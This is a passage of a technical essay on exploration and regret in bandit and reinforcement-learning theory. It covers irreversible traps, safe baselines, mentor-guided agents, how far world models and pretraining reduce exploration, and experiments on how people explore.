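A bandit has no states in which to get stuck, but a mistake can still be impossible to recover from if the loss from a single pull is unbounded. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that already has a policy for familiar cases. For each new case, the agent either applies the policy (commits) or abstains. Abstaining always yields 0, and the agent learns nothing from it. Committing yields at most 1 on average, but the loss can be arbitrarily large.

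In this model, each case is a point in space, and its distance from the origin measures how far it lies from the agent's experience. Committing has a positive reward at the origin. The expected reward changes by at most *L* per unit of distance, so similar cases have similar expected rewards.

The first theorem concerns agents that always commit on the first case, as standard bandit policies do when they begin by trying every arm. If the average distance of cases from the origin is infinite, such an agent has infinite expected regret for some reward function.

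For example, suppose half of all patients are at distance 2, a quarter at distance 4, an eighth at distance 8, and so on. Each group adds 1 to the average distance, so the average is infinite. If committing yields 1 minus the distance, the expected loss from treating the first patient regardless is also infinite. This result depends on extremely rare, extremely bad cases. If every patient beyond distance 1,048,576 were at that distance instead, the expected loss would be only 20 points.

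Caution prevents this loss, but it can't always lead to learning. Liaw and Plaut prove in their second theorem that no policy can guarantee sublinear regret when every case is at distance *T* from the origin, where *T* is the horizon.

The proof is short. Suppose that committing always yields 1 in one world, and that in another it yields 1 − *LT*, a large loss when *T* is well above 1/*L*. Both worlds satisfy the assumption about distance. Until the agent commits, its record looks the same in both, so the probability *p* that it ever commits is also the same. If it commits, it loses at least *LT* − 1 in the bad world. If it never commits, it loses *T* in the good world. When the two worlds are equally likely,

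average regret ≥ p · (LT − 1)/2 + (1 − p) · T/2 ≥ min((LT − 1)/2, T/2).

Regret is therefore linear in at least one world. (The published proof includes an extra factor, the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, which can be zero. The weighted average makes this factor unnecessary.) For *L* = 1 and 1,000 decisions, the bound is 499.5, almost the same as in the two-door problem.

This works only if the distance grows with the horizon. If every case were at distance 100 and *L* were 1, a single commitment could lose at most 99 points. Ignoring noise, the agent could try once, see which world it was in, and lose almost nothing relative to a horizon of a million. The regret from exploration becomes linear only when one mistake can lose about as much as the agent could earn over the whole horizon.

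### Known limits and safe baselines

Every method for avoiding traps gives the agent some information that it can't safely collect for itself. The simplest method is to tell it in advance exactly which actions are forbidden. This removes the two-door problem, but only if somebody already knows which actions to forbid.

An agent can manage with less if it has a baseline policy that is known to be safe. Suppose a hospital allows complications in at most 5 percent of patients on average, and the established treatment causes them in 3 percent. Even if a new treatment caused complications in every patient who received it, the hospital could give it to about 2 percent of patients and stay within the limit. At that rate, testing it on 1,000 people would take 48,500 patients in all.

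If the established treatment causes complications in 4.9 percent of patients, the same test takes about 951,000 patients. If the rate is exactly 5 percent, the doctor can't test the new treatment at all. Liaw and Plaut note that the regret bounds for such methods typically grow in inverse proportion to the gap between the established option's rate and the limit, and that the agent has to know this gap in advance. The harm per decision must also be bounded. The limit in this example protects the average patient, but not the individuals who receive a harmful treatment.

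*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses a cautious policy as a fallback. Each episode has a limit on total harm. Before each action, the method adds the harm so far to a pessimistic estimate of the harm that will follow if the agent takes the action and then switches to the fallback. If the sum reaches the limit, the fallback takes over immediately.

Suppose the harm budget is 10 and the agent has used 6. It may take an action with an estimated further harm of 3, but not 5. The estimate has to include future harm under the fallback, because the fallback may take over too late to prevent it, like a cautious driver who takes the wheel just before a crash. The agent tries riskier behaviour only inside a learned model of the environment.

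Wendl and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the expected harm stays within the budget in every episode, and they also bounded the regret. In their experiments, the method was safer and earned more reward than the alternatives. They also tested it on a physical machine. The proof requires a fallback that is safe under every model of the environment the agent initially considers plausible, known limits on how sharply the environment's behaviour can change, and a reset after each episode. If a disaster makes a reset impossible, the safety of the whole process depends on the fallback and the initial set of models being right.

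### Asking a mentor

A person may recognise dangers as they arise even when nobody can write them down in advance. A mentor is a supervisor who shows the agent what to do in the current state. In Kosoy's version, the mentor takes the action while the agent watches. The mentor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small chance of choosing the best action, so a mentor who acts almost at random among the safe actions is good enough.

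The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the mentor's behaviour. It acts alone only if, under every hypothesis it still considers, the mentor might choose the same action in that state. Since the mentor avoids traps, such an action is safe as long as the true hypothesis is still on the list. The agent drops hypotheses that become very improbable, so there is a small risk that it drops the true one.

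For an agent that looks about a million steps ahead, Kosoy's rates give a regret of about 32,000 and only about 32 requests for help. These figures account only for the horizon. Suppose there are ten hypotheses and ten actions, the mentor picks the best action at least 10 percent of the time, and a recoverable mistake loses about 20 points. The regret bound then exceeds the total available reward until the agent looks about a billion steps ahead, even ignoring a further constant.

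Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which works in any computable environment and doesn't need a finite list of possible environments. It asks a mentor to act when it expects to learn a lot from the result. Its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and it asks for help less and less often. But this guarantee covers only what the agent can still achieve from its current position. When Mentee acts alone, it follows its current beliefs, so a mistaken belief could lead it into a trap.

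Plaut and colleagues measure regret against a mentor who starts in the same state and acts separately, so an agent that falls into a trap is still compared with a mentor who may have avoided it, even if the agent then acts as well as it can. They also allow infinitely many states, so the agent has to apply advice about one state to others, as a doctor does with patients who are never exactly alike.

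Local generalisation is an assumption about when an agent can reuse a mentor's action from one case in another. Suppose the mentor chose an action for an earlier patient, and the agent uses it for a new one. The assumption is that the reused action raises the chance of catastrophe by at most *L* times the distance between the two patients, compared with the action the mentor would have chosen for the new patient. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the measure of distance would have to treat the two spots as far apart.

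The agent first works out what it would do by itself. If the mentor has already chosen that action in a sufficiently similar state, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. It also asks at random times to keep learning which actions the mentor prefers.

If states have *n* dimensions, both the regret and the number of requests are at most of order

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

apart from logarithms and other factors. The exponent is always below 1, so the loss per decision and the share of decisions that need help both approach zero. But it is only slightly below 1 when *n* is large, because the agent needs advice from every region of the space. Halving the distance at which two states count as similar multiplies the number of regions by 2^*n*, which is 1,024 for ten dimensions. Ignoring constants, the formula gives:

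| Dimensions (n) | Exponent | Bound for T = 1,000,000 | Share of T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 32,000 | 3% |
| 2 | 5/6 | 100,000 | 10% |
| 5 | 11/12 | 316,000 | 32% |
| 10 | 21/22 | 530,000 | 53% |

For ten dimensions, the regret bound is slightly more than the 500,000 that an agent loses by flipping a coin in the two-door problem. The bound is essentially *T* times a limit on the added chance of irreversible damage. That limit is 0.53 at this horizon, and lowering it to 0.01 would take 10⁴⁴ decisions.

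The bound covers the worst case, so a real agent might need much less help. Plaut and colleagues describe the bound as "only barely sublinear" for large *n* and say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest that an initial set of data could greatly improve the bound, because the agent would no longer have to ask about every region. Their agent also needs to measure perfectly how similar two states are, and nobody knows how to do this reliably for complex inputs.

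### Declining to act

When no mentor is available, an agent may be able to leave unfamiliar cases alone. Liaw and Plaut give a policy for this, which assumes that similar cases have similar results. Suppose the expected reward of committing changes by at most *L* = 0.1 per unit of distance between cases. Committing has a positive reward at the origin, so the agent knows before it tries that committing at distance 5 can lose at most 0.5 on average. The agent can also learn about nearby cases from one bad result. If committing has an expected reward of −0.5 in one case, it must be harmful in every case less than 5 units away.

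The policy commits only within a trusted region around the origin, and only where the evidence has not shown that committing is harmful. The region grows with the horizon because a given loss matters less over a longer horizon. For any fixed distribution of cases, the policy's regret is sublinear, but the bound worsens rapidly with more dimensions and with more cases far from experience.

Abstaining requires an option that is always safe. A program that sorts X-rays can pass a strange image to a radiologist, but a surgeon halfway through an operation can't safely stop. Abstaining also gives the agent no information about cases outside the trusted region, so it may never discover that its policy works there.

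### Withdrawing supervision in stages

A medical pilot program in Utah combines several of these methods. In October 2026, the state approved an AI system from Nolla Health that writes first prescriptions for acne (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve each prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, a physician checks a sample once a week. The pilot ends on October 5, 2027.

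In the first stage, the physician acts as a mentor and sees every decision in time to change it. Later reviews can stop the system from repeating a mistake, but they can't prevent the first one. From the second stage on, patients depend mainly on the system's built-in limits for protection. It can choose only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin, and it doesn't treat severe acne.

These limits are important because rare harms can easily go unseen in 100 patients. A harm that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 90 percent chance of not occurring among the first 100, and a 61 percent chance of not occurring among the next 500. Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the system's recommendations in real cases. But an overall agreement rate gives a choice between two equally good creams the same weight as a dangerous error.

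The Utah Department of Commerce makes a similar pilot by the company Legion conditional on physicians agreeing with the system on more than 98 percent of the first 250 requests (at most four disagreements) and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000 (at most nine). The system must also hand a patient over to a human clinician immediately if it detects warning signs such as suicidality or severe side effects.

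### When outside knowledge identifies the danger

One could object that the two-door problem is unrealistic because real doors rarely look the same. One of the researchers behind the "curiosity" theorem wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, and it bothered him that he might be missing a huge opportunity. Most adults don't share this worry because they know enough about gravity and other people's falls. Kosoy likewise notes that for any task a person can accomplish, people already have the knowledge needed to avoid the traps, so the difficulty is giving that knowledge to the agent.

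The objection holds for most familiar dangers, but the knowledge has to be very reliable. Suppose a label identifies the good door correctly 99 percent of the time. An agent that follows it has an expected regret of 0.01 × *T*, or 10,000 over a million decisions. This is one-fiftieth of the regret from guessing, but it still grows linearly with *T*. To keep the expected regret over a million decisions to at most 1, the chance of error must be no more than one in a million.

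The evidence needed for this grows only logarithmically with the horizon, as in the Lai–Robbins theorem, but the agent must have it before acting. If independent tests each identify the good door with 90 percent reliability, each one multiplies the odds by nine, so seven tests that agree are enough. Independence is hard to achieve, however, since seven studies of a drug in mice may all miss the same danger to humans.

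Outside knowledge works best when somebody else has already suffered the loss needed to gain it, or when the agent can practise on something replaceable. If a thousand agents face the same pair of doors, they need to lose only one agent to learn which door is safe, provided that the others wait and hear the result. A simulator serves the same purpose if it reproduces the danger. Near misses can also help. Plaut and colleagues mention that someone who has had serious food poisoning may become more careful about food, although their model doesn't include this kind of learning.

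Knowledge of which actions are dangerous is least reliable for actions that nobody has tried and that don't resemble anything familiar. A mentor doesn't entirely solve this problem. Cohen and colleagues point out that people may avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because they are too complicated or unfamiliar to think of. If an agent proposed such a sequence, the mentor might not recognise the danger. An agent avoids this risk while exploring if it leaves exploration to the mentor, but not if it proposes its own experiments and relies on the mentor to veto dangerous ones.

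While some doubt remains, a longer horizon makes it more worthwhile to risk a recoverable mistake, but not an irreversible one. Suppose an agent can give up a certain 0.5 per round to try an arm that always pays 1 or always pays 0. With 10 rounds, trying it is worthwhile only if its chance of being good exceeds 1 in 11. With a million rounds, a chance of about one in a million is enough, because the agent can switch back after a single bad pull.

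Suppose that a new action either raises the reward from 0.5 to 0.6 forever or leads to a trap that pays 0 forever. Trying it is worthwhile only if the chance of the trap is below 1 in 6. This threshold is the same for any horizon, because the possible gain and the possible loss both grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

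## How much a nearly correct world model removes

The lower bounds for bandits describe agents that start out knowing very little. But a doctor who has read the research on two drugs knows a good deal before treating anyone. A capable AI system may likewise have a detailed world model, which predicts the results of its actions. Such knowledge can cut regret to almost nothing or barely change it, depending much more on which alternatives it rules out than on its average accuracy.

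### When the logarithmic bound disappears

The Lai–Robbins bound applies only if the agent can't rule out that a worse arm is the best. Suppose one drug cures 60 percent of patients and another cures 50 percent, and the doctor knows from the second drug's chemistry that it can't cure more than 55 percent. No possible cure rate for the second drug is then above 60 percent, so K_inf is infinite and the bound doesn't apply. The doctor still has to learn that the first drug cures more than 55 percent, but can do so by using it.

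More accurate knowledge can be less useful. Suppose a doctor knows the exact success rates of 999 drugs but nothing about a thousandth. This doctor's knowledge is almost perfect on average, but the thousandth drug may be the best, and the logarithmic bound for it is the same as for a doctor who knows nothing about any of the drugs. Another doctor knows only that one particular drug cures more than 55 percent of patients and that the other 999 cure fewer. This knowledge is much rougher, but the doctor has zero regret because it is enough to prescribe the best drug every time.

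### Knowing the best mean or the gap

Partial knowledge can also remove the logarithmic growth in regret. *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits* (Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet, 2013) studied an agent that knows the means of two arms but not which mean belongs to which arm. In the doctor's case, one treatment cures 60 percent of patients and the other 50 percent. Under the paper's policy, the doctor gives each treatment once, then uses the one with the higher observed cure rate as long as that rate is above the midpoint, 55 percent. Whenever neither rate is above 55 percent, the doctor gives both treatments once more.

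The regret of this policy is at most Δ + 16/Δ at every horizon, for rewards with a standard deviation of about 1. For patients who either recover or don't, the bound rescales to Δ + 4/Δ, or about 40 lost recoveries. The Lai–Robbins formula gives 68 for a million patients and 102 for a billion. The regret stays bounded because each treatment's average is expected to fall on the wrong side of the midpoint only a limited number of times. Once the first treatment is clearly curing about 60 percent of patients, the doctor knows that the second can't be better.

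An agent that knows only the best mean, μ*, can keep its regret bounded. Bubeck and colleagues originally claimed otherwise but withdrew the proof, and Garivier and colleagues give a policy that achieves bounded regret. The constants are large, however. In the doctor's example, the limit on regret is about 400 recoveries, which is lower than the value from the Lai–Robbins formula only when there are more than about 10³⁵ patients.

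Knowing only the gap is not enough. Suppose the first treatment cures 60 percent of patients and the second is exactly 10 percentage points better or worse. However many patients receive the first treatment, their results don't show which. Bubeck and colleagues proved that in such a problem, with bell-curve rewards of standard deviation 1 on the uncertain arm, every policy has a regret of at least

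log(TΔ²/2) / (4Δ)

in one of the two cases. For a gap of 0.1 this is 21 at a million decisions and 39 at a billion.

Knowing the gap reduces the regret from exploration. An agent that doesn't know it must rule out the possibility that the worse arm is slightly better than the other. If the agent knows the gap, the nearest alternative is twice as far from the truth, so each pull gives four times as much evidence. For two arms with normally distributed rewards, Garivier and colleagues cite a policy whose regret has the leading term log(TΔ²)/(2Δ), compared with 2 log(T)/Δ in the Lai–Robbins bound. For a million decisions and a gap of 0.1, these terms are about 46 and 276.

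An agent may know the best mean but have only a rough idea of the gap, Δ. If it uses too small a value, ε, in the two-arm policy above, its regret can rise from order 1/Δ to order Δ/ε², so understating the gap tenfold can make regret a hundred times larger. Bubeck and colleagues also designed a randomised policy that is much less sensitive to this error. With a gap of 0.1, the same tenfold understatement raises its regret guarantee by only about 60 percent.

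### When one action reveals the value of others

In the basic bandit problem, results from one arm give no information about the others. In practice, options are usually related. If a 20 mg dose works better than 10 mg and 30 mg, a doctor who knows that the benefit rises to a single peak and then falls can dismiss 100 mg without trying it.

Todd Graves and Tze Leung Lai extended the logarithmic bound to such problems in 1997, and *Structure Adaptive Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits* (2020) states their theorem in modern form. Combes, Magureanu and Proutiere (2017), in *Minimal Exploration in Structured Stochastic Bandits*, give a version for any structure. They call an alternative problem "confusing" if a different arm is best in it but the arm that is really best would give exactly the same rewards. An agent that pulls only the best arm can never rule out a confusing problem. If the agent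 pulls each worse arm *a* about η_a · log *T* times, the least possible regret per unit of log *T* is the solution to this problem:

minimise Σ_a η_a · Δ_a, subject to Σ_a η_a · KL(ν_a, ν′_a) ≥ 1 for every confusing problem ν′.

The agent has to collect enough evidence against every confusing problem while incurring as little regret as possible. Evidence against one problem may come from several arms. If no confusing problem exists, the solution is zero and the lower bound has no logarithmic term.

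Combes and colleagues show that when the cure rate has a single peak across doses, only the two neighbours of the best dose need a number of trials that grows with log *T*. Suppose there are 21 doses, the middle one cures 60 percent of patients, and the cure rate falls by 5 percentage points with each step away from it. The lower bound is about 57 lost recoveries per unit of log *T* if the doctor doesn't know there is a single peak, and 19 if she does. Knowing this removes 18 of the 20 inferior doses from the bound but lowers it by only two thirds, because the two that remain are the hardest to tell from the best.

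Structure can also make it worthwhile to choose an option known to be bad. The doctor whose second treatment cures either 50 or 70 percent of patients might also have a diagnostic procedure that cures nobody but reveals the true rate. If that rate is 50 percent, ruling out 70 percent by treating patients loses about 16 recoveries over a million patients, according to the logarithmic formula. Using the procedure once loses 0.6 of a recovery on average. An optimistic policy such as UCB would never choose the procedure, because the procedure's highest possible reward is zero. Combes and colleagues report that even when rewards are linear in known features, no policy based on optimism or Thompson sampling can always reach the lowest possible asymptotic regret. Their own policy solves the minimisation problem for its current estimates, then explores at the rates given by the solution.

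### Uncertainty about the best action

Most knowledge makes alternatives unlikely without excluding them. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, distinguish "hard" knowledge, which limits what the environment could be, from "soft" knowledge about which possibilities are more likely. They bound the average regret of Thompson sampling, for an agent with a correct prior, by

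√(Γ · entropy · T).

The entropy measures how uncertain the agent is at the start about which action is best. If p_a is the probability that action *a* is best, the entropy is −Σ_a p_a log p_a. It is zero if the agent is certain and log *K* if all *K* actions are equally likely to be best. Γ is an upper limit on the "information ratio", which is the square of the expected regret in a round divided by the information the agent expects to gain in that round about which action is best.

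When the ratio is small, the agent can lose a lot in a round only if it also learns a lot. The information gained over all rounds can't exceed the initial entropy, and this limits the total loss. For *K* unrelated arms, Γ is at most K/2. With ten arms and a million decisions, if the agent has one favourite and considers the others equally likely, the bound is:

| Probability that the favourite is best | Entropy | Bound on regret |
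|---|---|---|
| 10% (no favourite) | 2.30 | 3,390 |
| 90% | 0.54 | 1,650 |
| 99% | 0.078 | 620 |
| 99.99% | 0.0012 | 79 |

Even 99 percent confidence reduces the upper bound on regret by only a factor of about five. The actual regret may be lower, and Russo and Van Roy knew of no general lower bound that depends on the prior.

Hard knowledge lowers the regret bound by reducing Γ. If rewards are linear in *d* known features, Γ is at most *d*/2, however many actions there are. For 1,000 equally promising drugs and a million patients, knowing that rewards are linear in five such features lowers the bound from about 59,000 to 4,200.

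The entropy counts only uncertainty about which action is best. If a doctor is certain that a drug is the best one, the entropy and the regret are both zero, even if the doctor doesn't know whether it cures 60 or 90 percent of patients. The measure is still too strict when there are thousands of nearly identical doses, because an agent can remain unsure which is exactly the best even when the differences between them no longer matter. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) refines the argument for such cases and recovers a nearly optimal bound for linear rewards.

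### The price of betting on a favourite

These averages assume a correct prior. Lattimore (2015), in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, asked what happens to an agent that explores less because it has a favourite, when the favourite turns out not to be best. If the agent keeps its worst-case regret to *B* whenever the favourite is best, then for some other arm its worst-case regret is at least of order KT/B. For two arms and a million decisions, ignoring constants:

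| Regret allowed if the favourite is best | Worst regret if the other arm is best |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 |

In the third row, an agent that may lose only 10 points when the favourite is better by 0.05 can pull the other arm at most 200 times. With bell-curve rewards of standard deviation 1, those pulls provide about one unit of evidence against the possibility that the other arm is better by 0.05. This is too little to tell which arm is better, so the agent will often stay with the favourite when it is worse and lose up to 50,000 points. Because of its constants, the published proof shows only that the loss is at least about 1,300 points.

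The trade-off is much milder for an agent that sees the results of every action, including those it didn't take. Lattimore, who calls the bandit result "elegant, but disappointing", cites a guarantee of order √(T · log(1/ρ)) for this setting, where ρ is the weight the agent gives an action at the start. With weights of 0.9999 and 0.0001, this is 10 for the favourite and about 3,000 for the other action, compared with 100,000 for the other action in the bandit setting.

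Betting on a favourite can still be sensible. If the favourite is best with probability 0.99, an agent that allows a regret of 100 has an average regret of about 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 10,000 = 199, much less than the 1,000 for an agent without a favourite. An agent that allows only 10 would be overconfident, because its average is about 1,010. If the probability is 0.9999, allowing 10 is about right and gives an average of 20.

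The same is true of assumptions about structure. *Causal Bandits* (2024) considers actions that may affect the reward only through an intermediate result the agent can observe, as a drug might affect survival only through blood pressure. With 1,000 actions, ten possible intermediate results and a million decisions, an agent that fully exploits this structure reduces its regret from about 32,000 to 3,200, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the structure doesn't hold, the same agent's regret can reach about 316,000.

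### Small errors over many steps

In an environment with states, a small error in the world model can affect a whole plan. The simulation lemma, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) traces to Kearns and Singh in 2002, bounds the error in a policy's predicted value. Let *e* be the share of probability the model assigns to the wrong next state at each step. For example, if a patient relapses with probability 0.100 and the model predicts 0.101, *e* is 0.001. Over *H* steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the error in predicted value can be of order *eH*².

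At each step, the model's prediction has a probability of roughly *e* of going wrong, and after that every later prediction may be wrong too. This can happen at any of *H* steps and spoil up to *H* steps of reward, so the loss can reach about *eH*². With *e* = 0.001 and *H* = 100, that is 10 points out of a possible 100.

The original lemma overstates the effect of large errors because it allows the total probability of having gone wrong to exceed 1. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, tracked how much the real and predicted distributions over states still overlap. At least a share 1 − *e* of the overlap survives each step. If the model's rewards are right and the discount factor is γ, the prediction error is at most

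1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − e)),

and they give an example with exactly this error. For γ = 0.99, which corresponds to about 100 steps:

| Error per step (e) | Original bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 91 |

An agent that plans with the model can lose up to twice as much, because the model may undervalue the best policy and overvalue a worse one. With *e* = 0.001, the loss can reach 18 points. But if the best policy is more than 18 points better than every other, the agent still chooses it and loses nothing.

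As a share of the total reward, the loss grows only linearly with the number of steps. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers this generally the best one can hope for. It suggests that errors often look worse in practice because researchers train models to predict a single next state with the smallest squared error, instead of the probability of each possible next state. If a car ahead may turn left or right, such a model can predict that it will go straight.

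### Why planners run into a model's errors

A planner looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward. A policy can rank highest because it is good or because the model overestimates it, so the search favours overestimated policies. Suppose 1,000 policies are each worth 50 points, and the model's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5. The highest estimate will be about 66, but that policy will still be worth 50. If one of the policies is actually worth 60, the planner will pick it only about 12 percent of the time.

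Averaging a model's error over the data therefore makes the model look more accurate than it is. A second version of the simulation lemma in the 2022 survey adds a term for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data, so the model's past accuracy guarantees less as the two policies diverge.

### Learning from recorded data

A good world model can replace a great deal of trial and error. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained an agent called Dreamer 4 to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions chosen based on the screen image. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to do this after learning only from recordings, without playing the game during training.

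The world model first learned to predict the next video frames from earlier frames and actions. Most of its knowledge could come from video without a record of the player's actions. The agent then learned to imitate the recorded actions and predict rewards. Finally, it practised inside the world model using reinforcement learning. Using a hundredth of the data, it did much better than the offline version of VPT, an earlier agent from OpenAI.

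Two features of the method limit the damage from model errors. Each imagined run starts from a recorded situation, so errors don't accumulate over the whole task. The training also penalises the agent for moving too far from a policy that imitates the recordings. This makes it harder for the agent to exploit the model's mistakes, but it also makes it harder to find a strategy very different from anything in the data.

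Hafner and colleagues point out that learning offline is useful for robots, because letting a partly trained robot act in the real world is often unsafe. But somebody had to explore the game to make the recordings before training began, and they bore any time lost to failed attempts. Regret measured from the start of the agent's own play leaves out this earlier loss. Recordings still reduce the total amount of exploration needed, since many agents can learn from the same ones, just as many doctors can learn from one clinical trial. For a new drug that nobody has tried, no such data exist.

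### How much of the answer pretraining already covers

A language model learns from a large record of people's work, including their experiments. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, studied how this pretraining affects the resources that later reinforcement learning needs. In their setting, the learner draws possible answers from the pretrained model and can request a score for an answer, for example from a person or a proof checker, with each request counting toward the resources used.

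The central quantity is coverage. For each answer, they divide its probability under the best policy by its probability under the pretrained model. The largest such ratio is roughly the number of answers one must draw before a good one appears by chance. Suppose a proof has 50 steps and only one sequence of steps is right:

| Chance that the pretrained model gets each step right | Average number of attempts per correct proof |
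|---|---|
| 50% | 1,100,000,000,000,000 |
| 80% | 70,000 |
| 95% | 13 |

Common training methods explore passively, scoring whatever answers the model produces, so coverage sets a lower bound on the number of scores they need. A method that chooses informative answers can avoid this bound. If rewards are linear in *d* known features, about d²/ε² scores are enough to find a policy within ε of the best, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With ten features and ε = 0.1, that is about 10,000 scores, even if the pretrained model almost never gives a good answer.

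Foster and colleagues proved that poor coverage still increases the computation needed. For every method in their framework, the number of answers drawn from the model must be at least on the order of the coverage ratio, up to a cap that depends on how far training may move the model from its starting point. Their method SpannerSampling needs few scores and uses an amount of computation polynomial in the ratio. Under further assumptions, a learner that explores step by step depends only on coverage of the individual steps, where the ratio in the 80 percent example is 1.25 instead of 70,000.

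Good pretraining can therefore greatly reduce the exploration needed to learn, and some of the remaining search can be done on a computer. This helps most when scores are expensive and sampling from the model takes little compute. Even 10,000 scores are far too many if each one requires a clinical trial.

### Checking a model without testing it

An agent with a nearly correct model would avoid much of its exploration by trusting the model, but it has to know that the model is nearly correct. Past success is weak evidence about actions it hasn't tried. In a confusing problem, as Combes and colleagues define it, an agent that takes only the action it thinks best sees exactly the results it expects, however long it continues. Recorded data have the same limitation if the people who collected them never tried the alternative.

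Checking every prediction of a world model directly would take a long time. If a prediction is wrong once in 1,000 times, there is still a 5 percent chance that 3,000 checks will all succeed. Checking 1,000 state-action pairs that many times each would take three million checks, and for each one the agent would have to be in that state and take that action.

A general theory can let an agent predict the results of untested actions from those of tested ones. Engineers don't need to build every possible bridge to know that most designs would fall down. But the agent then relies on the theory holding for the new case, which is the kind of bet Lattimore analysed.

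The agent can save effort by checking only for errors that would change its decision. Suppose a doctor's model predicts that a new drug cures 50 percent of patients, while the current one cures 60 percent, and the only error the doctor worries about is that the new drug might really cure 70 percent. If the model is right, testing the drug on 53 patients gives average evidence of 100 to 1 in the model's favour and results in about five fewer recoveries. If the model is wrong and nobody checks, there will be 100,000 fewer recoveries among a million patients. The test is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the model is wrong is more than about 1 in 19,000. But testing a million untried drugs this way would take 53 million patients. And no such test is safe if a single error could lead to a trap.

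## How people explore compared with optimal strategies

People already know a lot about the world when they make most everyday choices, which makes it hard to see how well they explore. Psychologists therefore give them bandit problems, usually slot machines on a screen, where almost everything they learn comes from the payouts. In these experiments, people generally explore more when exploring is more useful. But they often explore too much, and their choices are partly random, which an optimal agent's wouldn't need to be.

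### Comparing a person with an optimum

The experimenter first has to fix the horizon and tell the player what it is, because how much the player should explore depends on how many choices remain. The experimenter can then compute the Bayes-optimal policy, or use the Gittins index if later rewards count for less.

Researchers study how people depart from the optimal strategy by fitting models to their choices. In a typical model, each machine's score is its average payout so far plus a bonus for uncertainty plus random noise, and the player picks the machine with the highest score. The size of the bonus measures directed exploration, which means choosing an option because there is more to learn about it. The size of the noise measures random exploration, which means sometimes choosing an option that looks worse because choices vary randomly.

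Suppose a player estimates that one machine pays 52 points on average and another pays 50. If the standard deviation is 1 point for the first estimate and 4 points for the second, a policy like UCB that adds a bonus of one standard deviation compares 53 with 54 and picks the second machine. Thompson sampling draws a random value for each machine and picks the machine with the higher value. It picks the second machine 8 percent of the time if both standard deviations are 1 point, and 32 percent of the time if both are 3 points.

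*Theory of Choice in Bandit, Information Sampling and Foraging Tasks* points out that a fitted noise parameter in such models can't separate exploration from error, so a player who learns badly looks like one who explores a lot.

Ordinary bandit games also make directed exploration hard to detect. Players mostly choose the machine that looks better, so the one that looks worse is usually also the one they know less about. In *Cortical substrates for exploratory decisions in humans* (2006), Daw, O'Doherty and colleagues scanned people's brains while they played four slot machines whose average payouts drifted. The players' choices were described well by a simple rule that favours machines with higher estimated payouts but sometimes picks others. The study found no clear sign of a bonus for uncertainty, though other experiments have found one.

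### The Horizon Task

Wilson, Geana and colleagues solved this problem in *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma* (2014) by controlling what players knew before their first free choice. In each game of their Horizon Task, the computer dictates the first four plays, which show the player either two payouts from each of two machines or one from one machine and three from the other. The player then makes either one or six free choices. Each machine's mean payout stays fixed during a game, and individual payouts vary around it with a standard deviation of 8 points.

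The analysis uses only the first free choice. At that point the two kinds of game differ only in how many choices remain, so any difference in behaviour must come from the horizon.

The researchers analysed 30 students, who each played 320 games. When the students had six choices left instead of one, the bonus they gave the less familiar machine rose in 25 of them, and the noise in their choices rose in 28. In the longer games, players picked the less familiar machine about half the time even when its one payout was 8 points below the other machine's average.

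The optimal bonus also rises with the horizon, but people's bonus was larger than optimal. A rough calculation shows how much a player can lose by exploring too much. The true means differed by 4, 8, 12, 20 or 30 points. If a player considers these gaps equally likely in either direction, a machine that looks 8 points worse after one play has about a 19 percent chance of being better. Trying it once loses about 7 points on average. If the player then stays with whichever machine looks better, the extra information adds only about 1 point over the other five choices.

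The randomness in people's choices is harder to explain than the bonus they give to informative options. An optimal agent never needs to choose at random, however many choices remain, because it can work out the value of each option, including the value of what it would learn, and take the best one.

*Deconstructing the human algorithms for exploration* (Gershman, 2018) found both directed and random exploration by a different method. In one experiment, players chose between a machine that always paid the same amount and one whose payouts varied. In the other, both machines' payouts varied. Directed exploration shifts a player's choices towards the less certain machine, so it depends on the difference in uncertainty between the two. Random exploration makes choices less sensitive to the difference in estimated payouts, and under Thompson sampling it depends on the total uncertainty. A model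 that combined both kinds of exploration fitted the choices best.

Directed and random exploration also seem to have partly separate causes. According to *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex*, magnetic stimulation of that part of the brain affected directed but not random exploration. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* reports that how steeply people discount future rewards is correlated with the first kind but not the second.

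### Testing whether the noise is random

Apparent noise may be a pattern that the model leaves out, such as a player always avoiding a machine whose last payout was low. Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, tested this by secretly showing players the same four opening plays twice, several minutes apart.

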